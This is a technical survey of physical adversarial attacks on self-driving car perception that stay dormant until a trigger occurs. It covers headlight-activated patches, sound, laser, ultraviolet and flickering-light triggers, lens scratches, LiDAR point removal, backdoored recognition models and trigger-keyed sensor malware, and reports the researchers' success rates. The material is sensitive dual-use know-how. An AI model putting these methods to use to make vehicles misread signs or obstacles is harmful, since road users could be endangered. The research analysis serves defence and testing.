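# Conditionally activated physical attacks on autonomous vehicle perception

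## What a conditionally activated attack is

A conditionally activated attack on an autonomous vehicle is a physical change to an object, a light path or a sensor that has little effect until a particular condition holds, and then makes the vehicle misread its surroundings. For example, an attacker can add a small patch to a stop sign. By day the patch matches the colour of the sign around it, and a passing car recognises the sign correctly. After dark the patch reflects the car's headlights straight back, and the car's recognition software reports the wrong sign or no sign. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, built such patches and tested them outdoors.

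In that example, the patch is the perturbation, the physical change that alters what the vehicle's sensors receive. The headlight beam is the trigger, and the perturbation is in its dormant state while the trigger is absent. People who inspect signs or test vehicles will usually find nothing wrong if they check during the dormant state.

### From light to driving decision

A vehicle's perception system consists of the sensors and software that detect and locate objects, signs and lanes. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describe how a camera turns a scene into input for that software. Light passes through one or more lenses onto an image sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements under a mosaic of colour filters. A readout circuit converts what each element has collected into a number. An image signal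 processor then reconstructs full colour for every pixel, suppresses noise, corrects tone and often crops or compresses the picture before recognition software receives it. The software can also use one picture to set the exposure for the next. Kühr and colleagues criticize security research for concentrating on the scene and the recognition model and mostly skipping the stages between them. Some conditionally activated attacks depend on those stages.

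The readout step is the best example. Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the image one after another. A flash much shorter than a frame brightens only the rows that are collecting light at that moment, leaving a stripe across the picture. Dimmed LED lamps, which switch on and off very quickly, cause the same banding by accident. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, produced it on purpose with a modulated light source on seven cameras. From experiments partly simulated on driving and surveillance video, they concluded that well-chosen stripes could hide up to 75% of the objects a detector would otherwise find. Their attacker could not see the camera's output, so the stripes fell at random heights and could not target a single object. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used the same effect with a light source whose modulation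 the camera records but people do not see, designed to make a model give one particular wrong answer. The effect also applies to automotive cameras, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *L-HAWK* with examples from production cars.

LiDAR, the other sensor that matters here, sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a cloud of points in three dimensions.

Recognition software then processes the image or point cloud. An object detector finds objects, draws a box around each and labels it. A classifier only labels what it receives, which may be a region cropped by a detector. A hiding attack stops the software from detecting a real object, and a creating attack makes it detect an object that is not there. Other attacks leave the object detected but change its label or its apparent distance.

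A wrong detection in a single frame does not necessarily change how the car drives. After detection, the system tracks each object from frame to frame, combines data from several sensors into one estimate (sensor fusion), predicts where things will move, plans the car's motion, and controls the steering and brakes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks in *SoK* and worked out when an error persists through these stages. Tracking can bridge gaps, so an attack that works in most frames may have the same effect as one that works in all of them. Fusion can suppress a camera error if another sensor disagrees and carries more weight. An error causes hard braking only if it appears close to the vehicle or is predicted to move close to it.

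Their worked example is a non-existent car that an attacker adds to LiDAR data. A ghost car within about five metres would force the victim to brake directly, but it is difficult to create against a modern sensor. A moving ghost at medium range is more feasible, and the prediction stage may extend its path into a conflict with the victim, so that the planner still brakes. These rules rest on the judgement of two specialists, who drew a graph for each attack by hand and reconciled their differences. The rules are useful for deciding what to test for, but they don't replace testing. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) also exploits the way perception errors carry over into later stages. Fixed camouflage on one car biases the box that the victim's detector draws around it, the later stages turn the bias into an apparent cut-in, and the victim slows down.

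All of this assumes separate modules, but some newer systems use one trained model to go from sensor data to a planned path. Zhang and colleagues leave out these systems, which are also vulnerable to attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested end-to-end planners on recorded driving logs and reported a collision rate of 13.6% with one fixed patch and 38.4% when the attack could alter the pixels directly.

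### Why an ordinary patch affects every passing vehicle

An adversarial patch is a printed or applied pattern designed to cause errors in a perception model. The designer usually works on a copy of the model, or on a similar one, and adjusts the pattern until the output is wrong. Randomly varying the size, angle and lighting during this process helps the pattern keep working once it is printed and viewed by a moving camera. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains that patches are more practical than attacks that alter individual pixels because a patch can be a sticker or a free-standing poster, can work from anywhere in the camera's view, and does not depend on the rest of the scene. A patch does not have to be faint, but it is limited by the area it may cover and the colours a printer can produce.

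The same properties make it indiscriminate, because the pattern is always active and every passing camera captures it. Not every vehicle will err, since a patch designed against one model often fails against another. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, found limited transfer between two families of models that estimate distance from a single camera. But the attacker can't control which vehicles err, or when. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both conclude from this that a vehicle with countermeasures will eventually drive past and expose the patch. A conditionally activated attack leaves the pattern in place but causes no visible fault until the trigger arrives.

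### Where the perturbation sits and who supplies the trigger

Defenders can classify these attacks by the location of the perturbation, so that inspectors know where to look, and by the origin of the trigger, so that investigators can tell whether somebody had to be nearby at the time.

Most published designs put the perturbation on an object. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes ink on a traffic sign that becomes visible under ultraviolet light. Jiang and colleagues use a printed patch that takes effect when coloured light falls on it or when a particular object, such as a traffic cone, is nearby. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also use static patches, but their triggers act on the camera. Zhu and colleagues use sound to blur the picture, and Liu and colleagues use laser light to add a coloured stripe, so examining the sign alone would not reveal the trigger.

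The perturbation can also be in the light that reaches the sensor. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents an infrared display that vehicle cameras detect but people don't see, and that an attacker can switch on and reconfigure. In such attacks, the perturbation and the trigger are nearly the same thing. When the light is off, nothing acts on the camera, and only the device itself can be found.

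Attacks on the lens are rarer. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies small scratches on a camera lens or its protective cover. Under a compact bright source, such as another car's headlights, the scratch produces a streak across the image that disturbs the software's estimate of distance. In diffuse or weak light, the image looks normal. The paper compares six classes of attack and finds that only its own sits on the camera, needs no action after installation, depends on a condition and stays in place. The comparison omits retroreflective patches like the one on the stop sign, which share all of these properties except being on the camera.

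| Where the perturbation sits | The attacker supplies the trigger | The surroundings supply the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On an object | Zhu and colleagues (sound); Liu and colleagues (laser light); *The Fluorescent Veil* (ultraviolet light); Jiang and colleagues (coloured light or a nearby object) | Tsuruoka and colleagues (the victim's headlights) |
| In the light reaching the sensor | Köhler and colleagues; *Invisible Perturbations*; *The Spectrum Strikes Back* | None in the comparison by He and colleagues |
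| On the lens | None in the comparison by He and colleagues | He and colleagues (bright lights in the scene) |

An attacker who sends the trigger can choose the vehicle and the moment, but must have equipment within reach of the target. If the surroundings supply the trigger instead, the attacker can be far away when the attack activates, but gives up that choice. The headlight patch affects any susceptible car that arrives with its lights on, so the condition limits when the attack happens but hardly limits which cars it affects. A scratched lens affects only one car, wherever that car meets a suitable light. The columns overlap, since a traffic cone works as a trigger whether the attacker or a road crew puts it there.

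### One perturbation, two required outputs

Whatever the mechanism, a designer who starts from a fixed pattern faces the same problem. One perturbation must leave the model's output correct in one condition and make it wrong in another. The published methods express this as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that shrinks as the output approaches the one the designer wants:

total loss(*p*) = *L*( *f*(*x* with *p*, trigger absent), correct output ) + *λ* · *L*( *f*(*x* with *p*, trigger present), wrong output )

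Here *x* is the scene, *p* the perturbation, *f* the perception model and *λ* a weight that balances the terms. The designer searches for the *p* that minimizes the total, averaged over many scenes. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues add terms for smoothness and a natural appearance. The terms oppose each other most clearly in the version by Tsuruoka and colleagues, where both contain the model's confidence in the true sign. The search lowers that confidence in the night image and raises it in the day image.

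The two terms conflict because they share a single *p*. Models tend to give similar outputs for similar pictures, so the designer needs either a trigger that changes the picture substantially or a pattern close to the point where the output flips. The pattern may be strong enough to cause errors before the trigger arrives, or too weak to cause any afterwards. Accidental changes to the picture can also activate a pattern near the flipping point. Zhu and colleagues had to include the wrong kind of blur among their "absent" conditions so that the ordinary vibration of a moving car would not activate the patch.

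Jiang and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of sets. Each required behaviour has a set of perturbations that produce it. A working attack must lie in the overlap of all these sets and stay within a limit on how much it changes the object's appearance. Each new requirement can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. Jiang and colleagues also prove that a best perturbation exists, using the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum. However, that perturbation can still fail one of its conditions, and only measurement can establish whether the overlap contains anything.

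Their measurements, on digital images, suggest that it often does, but less often when the patch must meet several requirements at once. In one experiment, two colours of light each had to produce a different wrong reading of a traffic sign, and the sign had to be read correctly when neither was present. Against the classifier ResNet-50, the patch met the first goal in 87.3% of cases and the second in 99.7%, but met all the requirements together in only 65.4%. In another experiment, the trigger was a nearby object and the targets were object detectors. A patch that had to stay harmless until the trigger appeared succeeded on 69.9% to 88.0% of images, depending on the detector and the dataset. When the patch had to cause one error without the trigger and a different error with it, the success rate fell to between 41.6% and 54.9%.

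The second malicious goal may explain some of that drop, but part of it probably reflects the kind of error, since making a detector report a specific wrong object is harder than making it miss one. The model's task also matters. For models that label every pixel of an image, success stayed above 88% in both arrangements, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to these models' heavier use of surrounding pixels. The conflict between the terms is therefore real but varies greatly in size, and a low success rate against one kind of model does not show that another kind will resist the attack.

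Attack success rates also depend on what a study counts as a success. In their digital tests, Zhu, Liu, Jiang and their respective colleagues count a success only when the output is wrong with the trigger and correct without it. Tsuruoka and colleagues count every case in which the system misreads or misses the sign, whether or not it reads the sign correctly when the attack is dormant. The second definition is easier to satisfy, so any comparison of the two sets of figures should note the difference.

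### Who might notice

Stealth means how hard an attack is to notice, but studies define it differently. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* uses the word to mean that people cannot see the light. Zhu and colleagues distinguish how the patch looks from whether it avoids being activated by accident. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use it to mean that nothing exposes the attacker during or after the attack, and they treat whether the source can be traced as a separate matter. For anyone defending a vehicle, it is more useful to ask separately how easily people at the scene, the vehicle's software, and whoever inspects the sign or the car later would notice the attack.

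People can't see infrared light, and they have little reason to look closely at a patch that matches the sign's colour. Retroreflected light returns mostly towards its source, so a bystander sees much less of it than the victim's camera does. Fluorescent ink is less well hidden, because it is invisible only until ultraviolet light hits it, and then everyone can see it glow.

Software and people miss different kinds of attack. Köhler and colleagues explain that blinding a camera with a bright light is crude and easy to detect, because the whole image changes suddenly and the automatic exposure reacts. Their narrow stripes changed the common measures of image distortion only slightly but did more damage to object detection. As a remedy, the study describes an addition to the object detector's network that recognises the stripes. Obstruction detection, which recognises that a sensor's view is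 blocked, dirty, blinded or otherwise degraded, has less evidence to use while an attack is dormant, because the view may be perfectly good.

Later inspection more often favours the defender. A projected light leaves no mark on the sign, but a patch, a coat of ink or a scratch is still there the next morning, though an inspector may not recognise it as an attack. He et al. argue that a printed sticker on a lens has no innocent explanation, whereas a scratch passes for ordinary wear, and even the streak it causes looks like flare from a dirty lens. A retroreflective patch is dormant in daylight. Inspecting it at dusk with a lamp held close to the eye should reveal more, because this reproduces the trigger.

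### Backdoors and dormant sensor malware

In the attacks described so far, the vehicle runs the software its manufacturer installed, and the hidden condition lies in the physical world. Two related kinds of attack look similar from the roadside but work differently.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters the perception model during training so that it behaves normally until a chosen mark appears. In *FIGhost*, Yuan and colleagues make the mark with fluorescent ink on a traffic sign and activate it with ultraviolet light, as in *The Fluorescent Veil*. The ink in *The Fluorescent Veil* has to fool an ordinary model by itself, so its colour, intensity and size all affect the error, whereas in *FIGhost* it only triggers behaviour the model learned in training. The attacker has full control of that training, teaches the model to miss or misread signs that carry the mark, and publishes the model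 on an open platform, where a developer may download it. The training objective is again a weighted sum of two losses, one for clean images and one for marked images, but the attacker optimises the model's parameters rather than the mark's design. The two losses presumably conflict much less as a result, since a large network has ample capacity to learn one extra rule. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the attack in physical tests on object detectors and on vision-language models, which combine image recognition with text generation.

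Dormant malware puts the hidden condition in the sensor. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) placed malicious code in a LiDAR's processing chain. They worked in a closed test environment with the vendor's technical support, so the study does not demonstrate breaking into a production supply chain. The code stayed inactive until the sensor received a brief optical signal carrying a key, then added false points to the point cloud or removed real ones. In ordinary LiDAR spoofing, the attacker's light creates the false points, which requires exact timing and continuous aim. Here the light only had to deliver the key, which worked from up to 300 feet away and on a vehicle passing at 35 miles per hour.

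On a tactical autonomous vehicle running its production software, the malware caused an emergency stop, an aborted mission and a collision with an obstacle whose LiDAR points it had removed. The software combined LiDAR data with images from cameras that were working normally, but this did not prevent the failures. Hallyburton and Pajic consider the outcome consistent with heavy reliance on LiDAR for the shape and position of obstacles. A vehicle that weights its sensors differently might fare better.

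Much like a dormant patch, such code passes acceptance tests because they check normal performance and the trigger never occurs. A valid digital signature on the firmware does not rule out malicious code, which can be added before the firmware is signed. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend runtime attestation, in which the sensor proves to another computer what code it is running. The corresponding precaution for a backdoored model is to establish where the model came from and who trained it. Neither measure would reveal a patch on a sign or a scratch on a lens, because those attacks leave the vehicle's code unchanged.

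## Experiments in which the attacker sends the trigger

In these experiments, the attacker triggers the error by playing a sound or shining a laser or lamp. Several research groups have tested this since 2023 with real signs and moving vehicles, mostly in the same way. They drive a camera towards a sign on a closed road, record video, and later run each frame through recognition software on a computer. The errors rarely reached a planner or a brake, so the scores measure the effect on recognition, not on driving.

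Several of the scores use a definition that is easy to misread. For a chosen number of frames *n*, the researchers look for the stretch of *n* consecutive frames in which the attack did best:

score(*n*) = the highest value, over all starting frames, of (successful frames among the next *n*) / *n*

A slow drive in these tests gives about 300 frames, at 30 per second. A score of 100% over 150 frames means that the attack succeeded in every frame for five seconds, and the other five seconds are not counted. This is a sensible way to test whether an error can last long enough to matter, but reading the score as the success rate over the whole approach overstates how well the attack works.

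### Triggers that act on the camera

Some cameras use motion sensors to detect shaking and compensate for it. Sound of the right pitch makes the sensors register movement that isn't happening, and the camera's correction then blurs a picture that would have been sharp. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues built TPatch, the first patch activated by this kind of signal. They measured which kinds of blur they could produce with sound before designing the patch, because many blurs that look ideal in simulation can't be produced in practice.

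For the road tests, Zhu and colleagues mounted a smartphone on the front of a small autonomous vehicle and drove it towards the patch at 5 km/h, from about 15 metres away to within 2 metres. They ran three open object detectors on the video, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. These detectors all date from 2020 or earlier and recur in most of the studies below. Over the best 150 frames, the hiding attack on a stop sign succeeded 100% of the time against all three. The creating attack, which aimed for a false stop sign, averaged 86.4%, ranging from 64% for Faster R-CNN to 100% for YOLOv3. The researchers also tried each patch on the two detectors it was not designed for, and the success rate was 98.3% for hiding and 64.2% for creating. They suggest that a hiding patch damages features of the real sign that every detector uses. A creating patch must supply all the evidence of a sign itself.

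In a control experiment with the sound on but no patch on the stop sign, the sign went undetected in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames. Blur alone therefore does very little, and the attack needs both the patch and the sound.

The patch also usually stayed dormant without the sound. In drives at up to 15 km/h, the hiding patch caused the error in 0.6% of frames and the creating patch in 1.1%. On three different road surfaces, the rates were 0.2% and 2.2%. Zhu and colleagues had to simulate higher speeds digitally. Blur matching a car at 40 to 60 km/h in poor light never activated the creating patch in 500 images, while much stronger blur, equivalent to 200 to 300 km/h, activated it in 5.2%. Vibration can still activate the patch if it happens to resemble the trigger. Zhu and colleagues observed this occasionally, and the effect was abrupt.

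The attack's main weakness was its short range. In the default arrangement, the sound source sat on the victim vehicle, next to the camera. The researchers also tried a source in a car following about a metre behind and one at the roadside. Both still achieved success rates of at least 93.3% for hiding and 86.7% for creating over 150 frames. But sound fades quickly with distance. Over the best 50 frames, creating fell from 98% at 5 metres to 74% at 6 metres and 48% at 7 metres, while hiding fell from 100% at 6 metres to 70% at 7 metres. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attentive person might notice the patch, and that a source strong enough to work from the roadside is conspicuous. Both cameras in the study were smartphones with image stabilisation, and the attack cannot work on a vehicle camera without it.

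Liu and colleagues addressed the range problem in 2025 by replacing sound with a laser. The beam enters the camera directly, and the rolling shutter turns it into a coloured stripe across the image. The stripe and the patch together cause the error when they overlap. Success depends heavily on the stripe's position. When it covered only part of the patch in digital tests, the average success rate was 42% against one detector and 32.1% against one classifier.

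Scattering inside the lens was the harder problem. The lens spreads some of the laser light into uneven ripples, so the beam does not reach the sensor as a clean stripe. These ripples vary with the camera and the angle of the beam. Earlier work had imitated them with random noise from a normal distribution, which looks quite different. Liu and colleagues recorded the scattered light on real cameras and accounted for it when designing the patch. In digital tests with realistic noise, patches designed by the 2023 method succeeded in 15.2% of cases on average. Adjusting the patch and the stripe together raised this to 41.8%, and including the recorded noise raised it to 94.4%.

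A jump this large makes sense if the patch brings the output close to flipping, because a trigger that looks slightly different from the designed one may then fail to flip it. The same sensitivity makes the attack specific to particular hardware. Liu and colleagues prepared a separate set of patches for each of their four cameras.

Their headline comparison is 91.9% at 50 metres, against 59% for TPatch at 7 metres. The 59% is the mean of the 70% and 48% that Zhu and colleagues measured at 7 metres, just beyond the range they considered feasible. At 5 metres, TPatch scored 100% and 98%. The 91.9% averages hiding and creating attacks over the best 50 frames of a drive at 5 km/h, and appears to include only patches tested on the detector they were designed for. In those cases, hiding scored 100% and creating 83.3%. Over the best 150 frames, creating fell to about 44%. On a detector that the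 patch was not designed for, creating averaged about 27% even over the best 50 frames, while hiding still reached about 90%.

The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car, not from the patch to the car. In the moving tests, the patch was never more than 15 metres from the camera. In a stationary test, the creating patch had almost no effect beyond 12 metres because it was too small in the image. The laser therefore lets the attacker stand much farther away, but does little to make the error begin earlier in the approach.

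In tests with a parked car, the results depended heavily on the camera. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 88.4% for creating objects across four cameras and three detectors, but this average includes the frames without the laser, in which the correct output counts as a success. The average for triggered frames alone is 79%. On the smartphone, where the stripe came out very bright, creating objects succeeded in 100% of the best 150 frames against Faster R-CNN but only 23.3% against YOLOv3. A very bright stripe tends to hide objects, including the one the patch is supposed to create.

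The same study contains the fastest drives in this group of experiments. The researchers counted every usable frame between 15 metres and 1 metre from the patch, a stricter measure. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding attacks, from 85.3% to 52% for creating attacks, and from 69.3% to 32% for attacks that make the detector report one particular wrong object. The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on a faster target. Without the laser, the output was correct in 99.1% of frames in moving tests at 5 km/h. Existing patch detectors recognised the patch almost every time it was active but rarely noticed it while it was dormant.

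### Triggers that act on the sign

An attacker who lights the sign does not need to hit a moving camera. One method is to mark the sign with fluorescent ink, which absorbs ultraviolet light and emits visible light, so the mark shows only while an ultraviolet lamp is on. *ITPATCH*, a 2024 preprint by Yuan, Li and colleagues, described this attack, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper in 2025 as *The Fluorescent Veil*. The paper assumes an attacker who can observe a recognition model's outputs but knows nothing of its internal workings, and who searches for an effective mark by trial and error.

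In the physical tests they parked or drove a production car in front of a treated sign, recorded video with the car's own front camera, and analysed it on a separate computer. The car's own recognition software played no part. Both versions of the paper report 98.31% success in low light. In the 2024 version, this is the result of the creating attack against YOLOv3 in the dimmest setting, where the detector saw a stop sign on what was really a blank plate. Other attacks and brighter surroundings gave different results. Light on the sign is measured in lux, and the ranges cover two detectors for creating and hiding, and four classifiers for misreading:

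| Light on the sign | Creating | Hiding | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3–98.7% | 87.8–91.6% | 98.9–100% |
| 1,000 lux | 88.3–95.2% | 64.9–69.2% | 92.2–94.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 83.4–89.6% | 25.9–31.5% | 74.6–84.1% |

Ambient light weakens the contrast between the glowing mark and the rest of the sign, which reduces the success of hiding attacks most. Yuan and colleagues think that detectors respond readily to a new outline on a blank plate, but that it is harder to stop them from detecting a real sign. The most important result for a defender is that attempts to make a sign disappear mostly failed at 3,000 lux, and an average over all three kinds of attack would obscure this.

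Speed had a smaller effect over the narrow range tested. Between standstill and 15 km/h, the success rate for creating fell from 98% to 83% against YOLOv3 and from 91% to 77% against Faster R-CNN, while the rate for misreading stayed at 83% or more. To test whether the attack can single out one car, the researchers had several vehicles pass and lit the sign only for the second. The classifier mostly misread the sign for that car and read it correctly for the others, with some failures at the start, when the car was still far away.

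With the lamp off, the models recognised the signs normally. The ink became slightly more visible over five days outdoors, but Yuan and colleagues considered the change too faint for passing drivers or cameras to notice. The lamp has to be fairly close to the sign, about 2 metres away in these tests, because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light.

Jiang and colleagues' SwitchPatch also lets the attacker choose the error by changing the colour of light on a printed patch. One colour makes the detector miss a stop sign, and another makes it report a traffic light. In digital tests, the patch achieved both goals and remained harmless in ordinary light in 71.9% to 85.9% of cases, depending on the detector. The physical results were much lower, between 36.7% and 48.7%.

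The loss came mainly from the specific wrong label, which appeared in only 58.8% to 69.2% of cases, while hiding still worked in 96.1% to 98.9%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the colours in the simulation and those on the road, and to limited control over brightness. In one demonstration, the wrong label failed to appear only when the light was too strong. The patch also caused some errors without the coloured light, when the detectors read the sign correctly in 83.8% to 93.7% of cases. A manufacturer that logs recognition errors by location might notice this error rate even if nobody ever uses the trigger.

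In drives towards the sign at 18 km/h, with each goal tested separately, success rates were 75.4% to 88.0% for hiding the sign and 46.3% to 71.5% for making the detector mislabel it, depending on distance and detector. Jiang and colleagues report that the attack worked less well by day because sunlight washes out the coloured light.

Their second kind of trigger, an ordinary traffic cone beside the sign, needs no light but is very sensitive to placement. With the cone within 5 centimetres of the sign, YOLOv5 missed the sign in 95.5% of triggered frames. At 15 to 20 centimetres the figure was 51.5%, and beyond 30 centimetres the cone had almost no effect. Success also fell with camera distance, from 95.1% at 2 to 4 metres to 50.5% at 8 to 10 metres. A cone that a road crew happens to put near such a sign is therefore unlikely to activate the patch unless it almost touches the sign, and an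 attacker has to place the cone just as precisely.

The same approach works on software that estimates distance from a single camera. Jiang and colleagues fixed a patch to the back of a parked car and drove towards it. The patch was designed to make the car appear nearer or farther than it was, depending on the colour of the light. An error of at least 14% counted as a success, which is only 1.4 metres for an obstacle 10 metres away. At 3 to 6 metres, the "nearer" attack succeeded in 66.7% to 70.8% of frames, and the more dangerous "farther" attack in 41.7% to 45.8%. Both were weaker at 9 to 15 metres.

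### Attacks that need only light

Other attackers don't alter the sign beforehand and only choose when and where to shine a light, so the sign has no dormant pattern that could activate at the wrong time.

Infrared light suits these attacks because people can't see it. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some vehicle cameras leave the filter out to see better at night. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs. An unfiltered camera records the reflection as a coloured spot on the sign, and the spot changes how the software reads the sign. The attacker only has to keep a fixed beam on the sign to affect any susceptible car that passes.

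Indoors, with everything stationary, the attack succeeded against every model in the main test. For comparison, randomly placed spots succeeded 0% to 20% of the time on a stop sign and 10% to 100% of the time on a speed-limit sign. Careful placement therefore mattered a lot for the stop sign, but one detector failed to detect the speed-limit sign wherever the beam hit it. Sato and colleagues say the likely reason is contrast, since the spot stands out more on a white sign than on a red one.

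In the outdoor tests, a camera was driven towards the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, and the success rate was calculated over all recorded frames. The paper gives an overall minimum of 80.5%. With the main camera, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of frames at night and about 80% to 100% by day. The lowest rates came from one classifier reading a stop sign, while the speed-limit sign was misread in at least 99% of frames at every speed. In a related set of images without the beam, the classifiers identified 93% to 100% of signs correctly.

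These high averages include some abrupt failures. Sato and colleagues designed one attack for a camera 6 metres from a stop sign. It succeeded every time against YOLOv3 at 6 metres, but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres. A moving car would pass through the effective position in a fraction of a second. The same attack succeeded every time against Faster R-CNN at all four distances. The indoor tests of classifiers also used signs that the researchers had cropped out of the picture by hand, so they don't show whether a detector would have found the signs. The beam worked up to 25 metres from the sign, but not beyond that. Strong sunshine would probably defeat it unless the attacker used a far more hazardous laser, and for safety reasons nobody tested this.

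Researchers disagree about how many vehicles are exposed. Yuan and colleagues consider the infrared attack easy to counter because most commercial cameras have an infrared-blocking filter. Sato and colleagues reply, in effect, that vehicle cameras are a special case. They cite one production car whose cameras lack the filter, though they concede that manufacturers seldom publish such details. Both groups may be right about the cameras they have in mind. This is one of the few open questions here that a manufacturer could settle for regulators by documenting whether its cameras have the filter.

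An attacker can also shine infrared light straight into the camera. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this in *I Can See the Light* (2021) to make nonexistent objects appear and to disturb the vehicle's estimate of its position. According to Sato and colleagues, that attack needs a much stronger source, aimed continuously at a camera that is usually moving. The infrared display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* avoids the aiming problem in another way, by showing a picture that the camera captures like any other object in the scene.

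Visible light can also go unnoticed if it flickers fast enough. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) lit a sign with a lamp that looks steady to people but produces coloured stripes in a rolling-shutter camera. They call the attack GhostStripe, and the paper extends work from 2024. Flickering light had already fooled classifiers in single pictures. On the road, however, the stripes drift from frame to frame and the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, so the software's wrong answer keeps changing. A vehicle that monitors its own recognition results could treat these changes as a fault and hand over to the driver, so the researchers aimed for the same wrong answer in frame after frame.

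The attack has two versions, both of which track the approaching vehicle and adapt the flicker to its position. The first needs no access to the car and makes the sign unreadable fairly consistently, but the attacker cannot choose what the software recognizes instead. The second also uses a small sensor, hidden on the car beforehand, that signals when the camera begins each frame. This lets the attacker place the stripes exactly and choose which wrong sign the software recognizes.

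Guo and colleagues tested both versions at around 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, with a camera model that appears in the reference design of a major self-driving platform. The success rates of up to 94% and 97% in the paper's introduction come from the best single runs. On average, the first version made the classifier misread the sign in 81.5% of frames, but the classifier gave the same wrong answer in only about half of all frames. The second version produced the chosen wrong sign in 83.2% of frames. Without the timing, stripes still caused misreadings in 54.5% of frames, but the most common wrong answer accounted for only 22.4%. A version of the second attack that did not follow the car's movement succeeded in 35.3% of frames.

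These results depend on the sign and the classifier. In a stationary test, the first version caused misreadings of a stop sign in 89.8% of frames and of a yield sign in 54.8%, and against the yield sign it failed completely when the attacker did not know the model's internal workings. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the yield sign's distinctive shape. Both versions were also less effective when the recorded signs were tested on a different classifier, especially the second version, which has to produce one specific answer. Changing the speed between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference, but the camera's exposure time did. With a long exposure, neighbouring rows collect nearly the same light, so the stripes blur together, and the classifier never reported the wrong sign the attacker had chosen. Guo and colleagues do not expect long exposures to protect cars, because cars need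 short ones by day to avoid motion blur. With the lamp off, the classifier read all the recorded signs correctly.

A related attack uses laser light to hide obstacles from a LiDAR. The sensor discards echoes that seem to come from closer than a minimum distance, since these are usually reflections from the vehicle itself. In a physical removal attack, the attacker's laser sends false echoes that appear to come from inside this zone. The sensor keeps the false echo instead of the real one and then discards it, so the obstacle vanishes from the point cloud. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated this in *You Can't See Me* (2023), removing 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of cases with a moving vehicle. The attacker has to time the false echoes correctly and keep the beam on the sensor. Sato and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the removal attack, describe this continuous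 aiming as a major barrier to using such attacks on the road. When the beam stops, the obstacle's points return at once.

### What the attacker must do at the moment of attack

The success rates say little about how hard it is to carry out an attack on a particular car. The demands at the moment of activation differ more than the scores do:

| Attack | Prepared beforehand | Needed at the moment of attack | Highest speed tested |
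|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and patch (Zhu and colleagues) | Patch at the roadside or on a sign | Sound source within about 6 metres of the camera, or already on the car | 15 km/h |
| Laser stripe and patch (Liu and colleagues) | Patch matched to the camera | Laser kept on the moving camera, from about 50 metres | 50 km/h |
| Fluorescent ink (Yuan and colleagues) | Ink on the sign | Ultraviolet light on the sign from close by | 15 km/h |
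| Coloured light and patch (Jiang and colleagues) | Patch on the sign or object | Coloured light on the patch from close by | 18 km/h |
| Infrared reflection (Sato and colleagues) | Nothing on the sign | Fixed beam on the sign from up to 25 metres | 13 km/h |
| Flickering light (Guo and colleagues) | Lamp near the sign, and a sensor on the car if the attacker wants to choose the error | Live tracking of the car, with the flicker timed to its camera | 30 km/h |

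Attacks that require more precise aim tend to be more selective. A laser that must hit one camera affects only that car, but the attacker has to keep it aimed constantly. A beam or lamp pointed at the sign doesn't need to be aimed at the car, but every susceptible camera that sees the sign while the light is on will record the same thing. The attacker can then select a victim only by timing the light, which works on an empty road but less well in traffic. If several makes of car misread the same sign within the same minute, the likely cause is the sign or the light on it. If only one car was affected, the cause is more likely to be the camera or something aimed at it.

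An attacker can meet some of these demands in advance by having a sound source or timing sensor installed on the victim's car. This makes the attack itself easier, but someone must first get access to the vehicle. Zhu et al. and Guo et al. both suggest that this could happen during maintenance. The device stays on the car afterwards, so a physical inspection might find it.

Most of these attackers also need to know which camera the victim has, and many need a recognition model similar to the victim's. Jiang and colleagues assume no knowledge of the camera, and Yuan and colleagues assume no knowledge of the model's inner workings. The transfer results suggest that a matching model matters less for hiding a sign, which often worked against an unfamiliar detector, than for making the detector report something specific, which often failed.

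### What a few cameras at low speed cannot show

At 5 km/h, a car takes about ten seconds to cover the last 14 metres before a sign. At 50 km/h it takes one second, and the camera records about 30 frames, so a score over the best 150 frames is meaningless. It is also unclear whether higher speed would help or hurt the attacker. The attacker has less time and a harder target, as the laser tests at 50 km/h suggest, but the car also has fewer correct frames to recover from an error.

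Distance probably matters more than the frame count. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes comfortably, at about 3 metres per second squared, needs roughly 32 metres to stop, so it has to recognise a stop sign from farther away than the distance at which most of these experiments begin. If the software has already detected the sign at 40 metres and remembers it, hiding it at 15 metres may change nothing, but making a stop sign appear at 15 metres could still cause hard braking. The short range of the tests therefore casts more doubt on the hiding attacks, which have the highest scores, than on the creating attacks. Only Guo and colleagues tracked the car's approach from about 32 metres, and at the far end of that range the software detected the attacker's chosen wrong sign in fewer than half of the frames.

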